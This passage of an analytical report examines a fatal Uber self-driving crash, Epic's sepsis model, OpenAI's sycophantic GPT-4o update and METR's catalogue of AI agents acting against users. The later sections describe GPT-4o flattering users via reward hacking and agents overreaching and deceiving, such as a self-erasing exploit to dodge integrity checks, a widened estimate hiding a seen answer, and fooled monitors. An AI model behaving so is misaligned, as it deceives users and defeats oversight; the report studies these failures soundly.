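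This step also covers cases where the machinery does not carry out a controller's correct commands. Volvo and Uber had already identified such a case, in which the brakes received conflicting commands from Volvo's system and Uber's. Uber removed the conflict by disabling Volvo's system, which also removed the protection that system provided.

### Foresight and hindsight

Much of this information was available to Uber before the crash. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators said they met such people routinely. Managers knew that operators used phones. Uber itself had chosen to disable the Volvo system and to use the one-second delay. Other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two safety drivers, according to Fortune (2019). Researchers had studied automation complacency for decades, and in 2017 the NTSB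 had cited overreliance on automation as a cause of a crash in Florida. The *STPA Handbook* appeared only in the month Herzberg died, but Leveson had published the theory behind it in 2012.

The rule about discarded history would have been harder to find, because an analyst would have needed detailed knowledge of the software and a reason to pursue that question among many others. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of labels, or that the software and the operator would fail in the same few seconds. The simulations of Volvo's braking also came after the crash.

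STPA is a way to identify worst cases, and it does not estimate how likely they are. An analysis would have listed the Tempe scenario alongside many that never happened, and Uber's managers could still have accepted the risk. It is also easy to produce a convincing analysis once the outcome is known. Leveson and Thomas report some evaluations in which analysts had not been told of a past accident, and only those using STPA found its cause. That is the right kind of test, but Leveson and Thomas developed the method and promote it.

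Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the report that the events were predictable "except for the exact time and place". This overstates how predictable the software's chain of errors was, but it fairly describes the conditions in which one distracted person became the last safeguard.

### What an adversary model would have added

Nothing in the investigation suggests that the software worked against its overseers. It gave control to the operator as soon as she turned the wheel, and its logs recorded its mistakes in detail. Monitoring it for deception or restricting its access to other systems would not have prevented Herzberg's death. Leveson and Thomas extend STPA to security by asking at the last step whether an attacker could have caused each scenario, for example by faking a sensor signal. That question is sensible for any self-driving car, but no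 attacker was involved in the Tempe crash.

Security specialists' habits would have been more useful than their suspicion of the machine. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, much like the program in MIRI's example that survives an enormous number of random inputs. A tester trying to defeat the software might have simulated people with bicycles, pushchairs or shopping trolleys until the labels began to switch. Security specialists would also have questioned Uber's assumption that a lone employee would obey the phone rule for hours at night. Anyone who expected some employees to break the rule would have checked the video regularly.

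A good safety engineer might have recommended the same measures. Shah and colleagues' confidence in standard safety practices depends on companies following them, and Uber had weakened several.

### Changes at Uber and in the rules

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and a new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also created a separate safety department.

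Uber now left Volvo's emergency braking on. Engineers had made this possible by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and setting rules for conflicting brake commands, so the technical obstacles had been solvable. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked without the one-second delay, even when braking could only soften an impact. In Uber's simulation, it recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash. The engineers already knew the details of this case, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different one.

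Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing, but by November 2019 the state had not changed its rules, and other companies could still test as Uber had. Pennsylvania issued guidance on testing in July 2018, and officials there told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced it. The NTSB wanted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to require safety assessments from companies and to evaluate each one. Submission was voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had submitted an assessment, while 62 had permits to test in California alone.

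Federal crash reporting became compulsory in mid-2021, when NHTSA issued an order to 108 companies, as FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes* reported. The order covers automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control speed but needs a driver to keep watching. The Tempe crash would have met the order's criteria for reporting. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* explains that a crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the outcome was serious enough, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an inflated air bag.

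NHTSA relaxed the order in a third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025. Consumer Reports objected that companies no longer had to report a Level 2 crash just because the car needed towing. Companies must still report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, if the car hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag inflated. In its 2026 *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA sought to extend the reporting requirement, and it accepted comments until 25 June. Consumer Reports told the agency in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that mandatory reporting remained essential.

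Compulsory reports are a better record than the news-based databases because they do not depend on a journalist noticing a crash. They would still have given little warning of the Tempe crash. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while the software was driving. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the Uber car, and none involved an Uber car hitting a pedestrian. The operators' regular encounters with people crossing the road and the videos of operators on their phones were better warnings, but no one would have had to report them because they were not crashes.

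## How the Epic sepsis model failed in hospitals

A crash is hard to overlook, but a hospital can use a prediction tool for years before anyone measures how often it is wrong. Epic Systems, which makes the record-keeping software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use, sold hospitals a model to predict sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is easy to confuse with other illnesses in its first hours, and the model was meant to warn staff in time.

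### The score and the alerts

The first Epic Sepsis Model was a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and converts the sum into a risk score, here from 0 to 100. The inputs included vital signs, laboratory results and antibiotic orders. Epic fitted the weights to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes and alerted staff when it reached a threshold the hospital had chosen. A lower threshold misses fewer patients but produces more alerts (MedCity News, 2021). Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

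After an alert, a nurse or doctor still had to examine the patient and decide what to do. The model could therefore help only if its alerts gave them new information and they had not started ignoring the alerts because of earlier false alarms.

Hospitals had little independent evidence on either point. About 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted the tool since 2017, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*. The tool did not need Food and Drug Administration review, and no formal system tracked its performance across sites. Buyers relied mainly on Epic's own figures, though these did show many false alarms. In an Epic report that the journalist Amy Carpenter Aquino cited in 2019, only 16% of alerts were correct at a low threshold.

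### The test at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 adults during 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. The study counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a relevant diagnosis code and the patient showed two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

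The Michigan test's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan test found 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while sending alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

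| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff who responded only to the first alert for each patient would have examined eight people to find one with sepsis. Responding to every alert would have raised that figure to 109, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The absence of an alert was also weak evidence against sepsis, lowering a patient's risk only from 6.6% to about 5.4%.

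These figures do not measure how many patients came to harm. Doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients the model missed and to most of those it caught. Of the 22 patients in the table that it caught, about five had not received antibiotics in time, and those five are the ones an alert could most plausibly have helped.

Epic objected that the researchers had used a low threshold and said a higher one would suit attending doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But the model already missed two thirds of cases at the threshold the researchers used, and it would have missed more at a higher one. Raising the threshold also could not have improved the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Epic had a better argument when it compared the model with older tools, since a weak model can still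 improve on them. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director said that in Epic's own analysis the model was more sensitive than a common checklist and produced alerts for 27% fewer patients.

### Learning from the doctors' orders

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to two of Epic's decisions. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, at about the time they recognised them. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was of little use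 to a hospital, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much this mattered. They calculated the model's accuracy on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. They counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs of treatment.

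| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model does no better than guessing. Researchers call the problem label leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the inputs. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the model's score, which then triggers a sepsis alert to the same doctor. Leakage may not explain the whole decline, since the model also had less data earlier in a patient's stay.

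The leak resembles reward hacking more than distribution shift. Epic could have found it at its original three health systems, with the same patients, by excluding the scores calculated after treatment began.

Differences between hospitals may also have contributed to the poor result. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a nine-hospital study that found the original model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. This is a form of distribution shift, but the Michigan test was not designed to separate its effect from that of the faults in Epic's labels. The events of the following spring are a clearer example of distribution shift.

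### What changed in spring 2020

Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) attributes the decision to spurious alerts after COVID-19 changed the hospital's mix of patients. According to the paper, the pandemic altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

Suppose, for example, that 100 patients have a fever and fast breathing, and 20 of them have bacterial sepsis. A formula fitted to these patients will give anyone with both signs a risk of 20%. Then 100 COVID-19 patients arrive with the same signs, but only four of them have bacterial sepsis. The true risk in the combined group is now 24 in 200, or 12%, but the formula's weights are fixed, so it still gives everyone 20%. If that score is above the alert threshold, the number of alerts doubles without any change in the software,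 and 96 of the 100 new alerts are false.

The available data cannot fully rule out that alerts rose because the pandemic brought in more patients with real sepsis, in which case the alerts could have been as accurate as before. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain the higher share, and the study did not measure the alerts' accuracy. The judgement that the alerts were spurious comes from Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the Michigan committee that turned the alerts off.

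Nurses' complaints prompted that decision, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts had already reached 15% by the second week. A daily count of these patients might therefore have prompted a review sooner, but someone would still have had to examine them to learn whether the alerts were wrong.

Most shifts in patient data happen more slowly than those caused by a pandemic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a different sepsis model, which researchers had fitted to intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. The paper reports that for every 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in the original period. Few nurses would notice such a small change over a decade.

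### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records. Epic also replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Clinicians' behaviour still affects the labels, because an infection counts as suspected only if they order cultures and antibiotics.

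The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had first tuned it to local data. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients. Excluding scores produced after clinicians had begun to act lowered the new model's range only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, so it depends much less on clinicians' orders than the old model did.

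False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. Michigan's results, at the bottom of that range, imply that of every 1,000 patients, 41 had sepsis, and the model flagged 25 of them along with about 163 patients who did not have it. This is close to the old model's record in 2018 and 2019, though the two studies defined sepsis and selected patients differently. Most patients never develop sepsis, so even a low error rate among them produces more false alarms than true ones. The Michigan figures also omit the 30% of the hospital's sepsis cases in which patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before the blood count that the model requires.

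Two further studies ran the new model without showing its scores to staff. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, retrained it for the Mass General Brigham hospitals and obtained an AUC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3. But about two thirds of their 198,494 encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and most of these patients were easy to distinguish from people with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. Under the CDC's surveillance definition, it was 0.69.

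Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without local training at three hospitals near Boston. It had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one when judged by each patient's highest score, the usual method. They then checked, hour by hour through each stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a prediction, which is closer to what a doctor wants to know. By this measure, the AUC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

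It is still uncertain whether the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested a benefit from Epic's model, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%. That study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and staff who were looking harder for the condition may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved nobody. The original model remains in use. In August 2025, Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that more than 100 organisations still had it, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were running the new version.

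### Local monitoring and the rules

To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more patients than it expected, or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients, and note that many hospitals don't test such tools this way.

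Finlayson and colleagues describe how a hospital might monitor a model. A committee first runs the new model without showing its output to clinicians, then tracks its inputs, outputs and accuracy after launch. Staff need an easy way to report odd results, and the committee must be able to retrain the model or turn it off. The changes to look for include new laboratory equipment, a merger that brings in different patients, payment rules that alter how doctors record diagnoses, and even routine software updates, which can change the meaning of an input.

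US rules have focused on what developers disclose. Healthcare Dive reported that a 2023 federal rule required developers of certified health software to tell users how a predictive tool should be used, what its known risks are and how they maintain it. These "model card" requirements took effect at the start of 2025. ONC, the office that issued them, now wants to remove them entirely through *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, which was still a proposal in August 2026. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the proposal would also remove related risk-management requirements. ONC's reasons include a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness.

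Hospitals could have learned from a good model card that Epic had used billing codes and counted sepsis from the moment of treatment. But Michigan needed its own monitoring to find out in April 2020 that its alerts had become unreliable, and the disclosure rule does not require such monitoring.

### Success under the wrong conditions

Nobody in this case wanted the model to fail, and a logistic regression has no aims. Shah and colleagues would class the failure as a mistake, which they expect standard testing to control. But Epic tested its model on a large number of patients and reported results that were correct by its own definitions. Those tests included scores that came too late to help, and they could not include patients with COVID-19 because the disease did not yet exist.

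Developers of more capable systems have the same problem. They can test a system only in situations they can think of and set up, but people will use it in others. Good behaviour in tests is evidence about new situations only to the extent that those situations resemble the tested ones in the respects that matter, and these respects may be hard to identify beforehand. Fever, for example, was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis until COVID-19 made it a much weaker one. The sepsis model's failure is therefore a reason to doubt that good test results will carry over, even for someone who thinks scheming is far-fetched.

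The sepsis case is a much weaker guide to what a capable system would do after such a failure. The sepsis model could only produce a number, which clinicians were free to ignore, and Michigan could switch it off. Some researchers expect the most important shift to come when systems can resist correction. An adversary model would have added little at Michigan except a useful habit of security testers, who ask how a system could pass a test and still be useless. Asking this about Epic's evaluation leads fairly directly to the antibiotic orders.

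## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike the sepsis model, a chatbot develops a way of interacting with people during training. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default language model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised users and agreed with them far too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them when they need correction.

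### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". This exchange appears in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

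Late on Sunday, OpenAI reduced much of the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which had made the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous". It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found the first account thin, compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

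### How the rewards came to favour flattery

OpenAI starts with a model trained on a large body of text and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models' behaviour. The weights on these signals determine which responses score highest.

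The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes that included work on memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

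OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave to different training signals, but an invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 9 out of 10 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 for quality and 9 for approval. Engineers are considering two training changes, each of which would move 20 percentage points of weight from quality to approval.

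| Version | Weight on quality | Weight on approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 90% | 10% | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| With either change alone | 70% | 30% | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| With both changes | 50% | 50% | 7.0 | 7.5 |

An engineer who tested each change separately would see the frank answer score higher both times. With both changes in place, the flattering answer scores higher, and every further round of training makes flattery more likely. OpenAI's process had the same weakness because it often tested many small adjustments separately before combining them. Each part of the April update had looked beneficial on its own.

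How strongly people favour flattery depends on whom developers ask. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between responses. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, though often the user had been right. But in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they like, the gap was 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. ChatGPT's buttons probably resemble Chatbot Arena more closely, although users give a thumbs-up to a single answer rather than choosing between two.

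Combining the signals into one number also hides why an answer scored well. Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the reward into five terms, including one for factual correctness and one for resistance to social pressure. This reduced sycophancy in all five models they trained.

### Why the tests looked good

Before a release, OpenAI ran fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in any of the tests that informed its decision to release the update, although its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

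OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. That result was weak evidence of quality, because the update had trained the model partly on users' approval, which the A/B test also measured and which flattery would increase. Epic's evaluation of its sepsis model had a similar flaw.

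The warning came from people who talked to the model. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt wrong. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, some expert testers felt that the behaviour was "slightly" off, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. Either way, managers gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' doubts.

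### Harm to users

HH was in use for less than a week, so it can't account for most of the harm that people have since linked to ChatGPT's agreeableness. In March, before the update, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was receiving emails from people who believed the chatbot was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman acknowledged that GG, the version OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. OpenAI didn't restore an older version because that would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. ChatGPT's default model didn't become markedly less validating until August, with GPT-5.

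Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told one accountant that he was living in a simulated reality. These cases make harm from sycophancy plausible, but they cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but this figure has the same limitation.

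Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports Iowa's claim that ChatGPT encourages paranoia and preys on vulnerable people while pretending to be compassionate. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. The suits are allegations about ChatGPT in general, not findings about the April update. The states also dispute that ChatGPT's agreeableness was an accident, arguing that OpenAI engineered it to win users' trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

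Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, though for milder harms. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight turns of conversation, those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more "in the right" than the other group and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people read replies to imagined conflicts. All three experiments measured people's intentions rather than their later behaviour.

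Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the chatbot more. If people cannot tell that flattery has distorted their judgement, a developer can't learn about it from their ratings. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude and found a similar pattern. In the rare conversations that undermined users' ability to make decisions, the users at first rated the exchange positively, according to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*.

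### How common sycophancy was in 2026

OpenAI trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

Progress elsewhere has been uneven. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that average sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. All of them gave users more considerations for the choice they were leaning towards than against it, and newer models were no better or worse than older ones. This test can count a reasonable answer as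 sycophantic, since a user's first inclination may be sound.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a stricter measure, which counts agreement only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to elicit such agreement, so the results are not rates for ordinary conversations. The models' rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a paragraph about the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, which is a concern for chatbots that remember their users.

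Anthropic examined people's requests to Claude for personal guidance in March and April 2026. Its classifier flagged sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic then added training data on personal guidance, and its next model, Opus 4.7, had half its predecessor's rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships.

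### Misaligned without being adversarial

GPT-4o was misaligned in the ordinary sense of the word, because training made it sycophantic even though the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The behaviour was also a form of reward hacking, with users' approval as the score.

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model worked against its overseers. Its flattery was open, and testers noticed it before the public did. A scheming system would have had reason to answer the testers frankly and flatter only other users. When OpenAI changed the model's instructions, the flattery decreased, and the company then replaced the model without any reported resistance from it. In an experiment, reward hacking has led to wider misbehaviour, but OpenAI described nothing like that here. The company may not have looked for hidden aims, but the rewards used in training are enough to explain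 the flattery.

Such a model may not even be seeking approval. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that when a user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, models followed the source more often. On this account, models give too much weight to any position in a conversation, including the user's. The finding concerns factual questions, so it doesn't explain the praise for the cereal cafe.

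Users whose ratings helped train the model were, in a small way, among its overseers, and flattery makes people worse judges of the answers they get. A system can therefore weaken oversight without opposing it. Shah and colleagues' scheme would probably count this as misalignment, but calling the model an adversary would suggest monitoring it for deception when the problem was in the ratings.

On the hazard reading, the cause was a faulty release process. A safety engineer would say that very little prevented OpenAI from releasing a model that encouraged people's delusions, since testers could object to a release but could not block it. The employees' doubts, Anthropic's earlier test and the separate testing of changes all support this reading. So does commercial pressure, because the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success. OpenAI's remedies were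 mostly changes to the process. It promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good, and to announce even subtle updates.

The adversary-centric reading puts more weight on the finding in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that all 102 models leaned towards their users, which a faulty process at one company cannot explain. On this view, training does not reliably produce the aims developers intend, and they may learn what it did produce only after release. OpenAI had written down the behaviour it wanted, and its staff knew about the risk of sycophancy, yet it still released the flattering update. A more capable system might acquire a tendency much harder to spot than gushing praise. But the wide range among the 14 models, and Anthropic's improvement after targeted training, suggest that developers can greatly reduce an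 unwanted tendency once they measure it. The case supports the claim that training can produce behaviour developers did not intend, but gives no evidence that the result will be a system with hidden goals.

The two readings disagree most about the repair. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on GPT-5's release, says that less blatant flattery is a large improvement but raises the concern that training against the visible kind will eventually teach models to flatter without people noticing. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, and its system card acknowledges that models can learn to trick fallible graders. Training will not remove subtle flattery that the grader misses, and a test with a similar grader will not find it.

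Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but unable to pick up harmful patterns over long conversations. Measuring how conversations with a new model change people's judgements, as Cheng and colleagues did, would be a more direct check than grading the model's wording.

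## METR's catalogue of agents acting against their users' intentions

The flattering GPT-4o affected people only through what it told them. An agent can also edit files, use passwords and change its own permissions, and it may do these things against instructions without harming anyone. Suppose a user tells a coding agent not to update a live website, and the agent updates it anyway. If the new version works, there is no harm to record in the incident databases, even though the agent disobeyed.

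Most such episodes seem to do little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects users' complaints about agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. In July 2026 it held 3,607 unverified complaints. A language model rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3% severe.

Even episodes that reach a harm database may not be counted separately. In the OECD's incident monitor, a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), covers a study of nearly 700 cases of AI systems ignoring instructions, evading safeguards or deceiving people.

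Some researchers have therefore begun to record what agents did, whether or not it caused harm. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, for example, covers agents' activity on the public internet, including attempts to get past websites' bot checks. METR also grades each case in its catalogue by how far the agent went and how much it hid.

### How METR grades an incident

METR began the catalogue for a study of the most advanced agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. By June, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which an agent had clearly acted against its user's intention. The count was still 44 after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

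Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own tests of what models can do. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes about new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes most of these 24 happened in real use. Companies in the study shared the remaining two cases anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

METR grades each case on two scales, defined in its *Progress Report* (2026). Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope and boundaries its user intended, for instance by breaking out of a closed test environment or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception is what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to the user or choosing the method least likely to get it caught.

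Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it defeats routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists people actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then places the case within its tier. It rates overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a human, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

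Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs, so METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught every case if companies had applied it.

That judgement covers only incidents that somebody caught, and METR acknowledges that companies may have missed, or kept quiet about, much more severe ones.

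METR also has more direct evidence about monitoring, from one of its researchers who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the researcher's private notes would have revealed the plan almost immediately if the monitors had been able to read them. Current models work through hard problems in written reasoning that monitors can read, so METR thinks these models would find it very hard to do the same.

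### Two cases on the scales

Secure AI Now's newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes an agent that designed an exploit to erase itself after running. The erasure was meant to avoid file integrity checks, which compare files with a stored record and flag any change. Using an exploit to get around a restriction is overreach, and making the exploit erase itself is deception. Both probably belong in the middle tiers, since the agent was evading an automatic check, not a human investigator. The erased file would also have left traces in the agent's transcript, so a case like this can look alarming but still be easy to catch for anyone who reads the transcript.

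Another agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem it was supposed to estimate. It widened its confidence interval, the range in which it claimed the true value probably lay, so that the result would not look "implausibly tight". There was little overreach, because the agent had not broken through any barrier to see the answer. The deception was subtler than in the first case, because a reviewer who looked only at the result would have seen a good estimate with a sensible margin of error.

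Researchers who analysed this model's internal activity found that features related to "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" were active at the time. This makes an innocent explanation less likely, although researchers label features by interpreting patterns of activity and can mislabel them.

### What the selection leaves out

The catalogue cannot show how common these behaviours are. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and kept the 18 cases that seemed most interesting in a quick review. Deceptive cases are more interesting than clumsy ones, so the figure of 25 in 44 probably overstates how often overreach and deception occur together.

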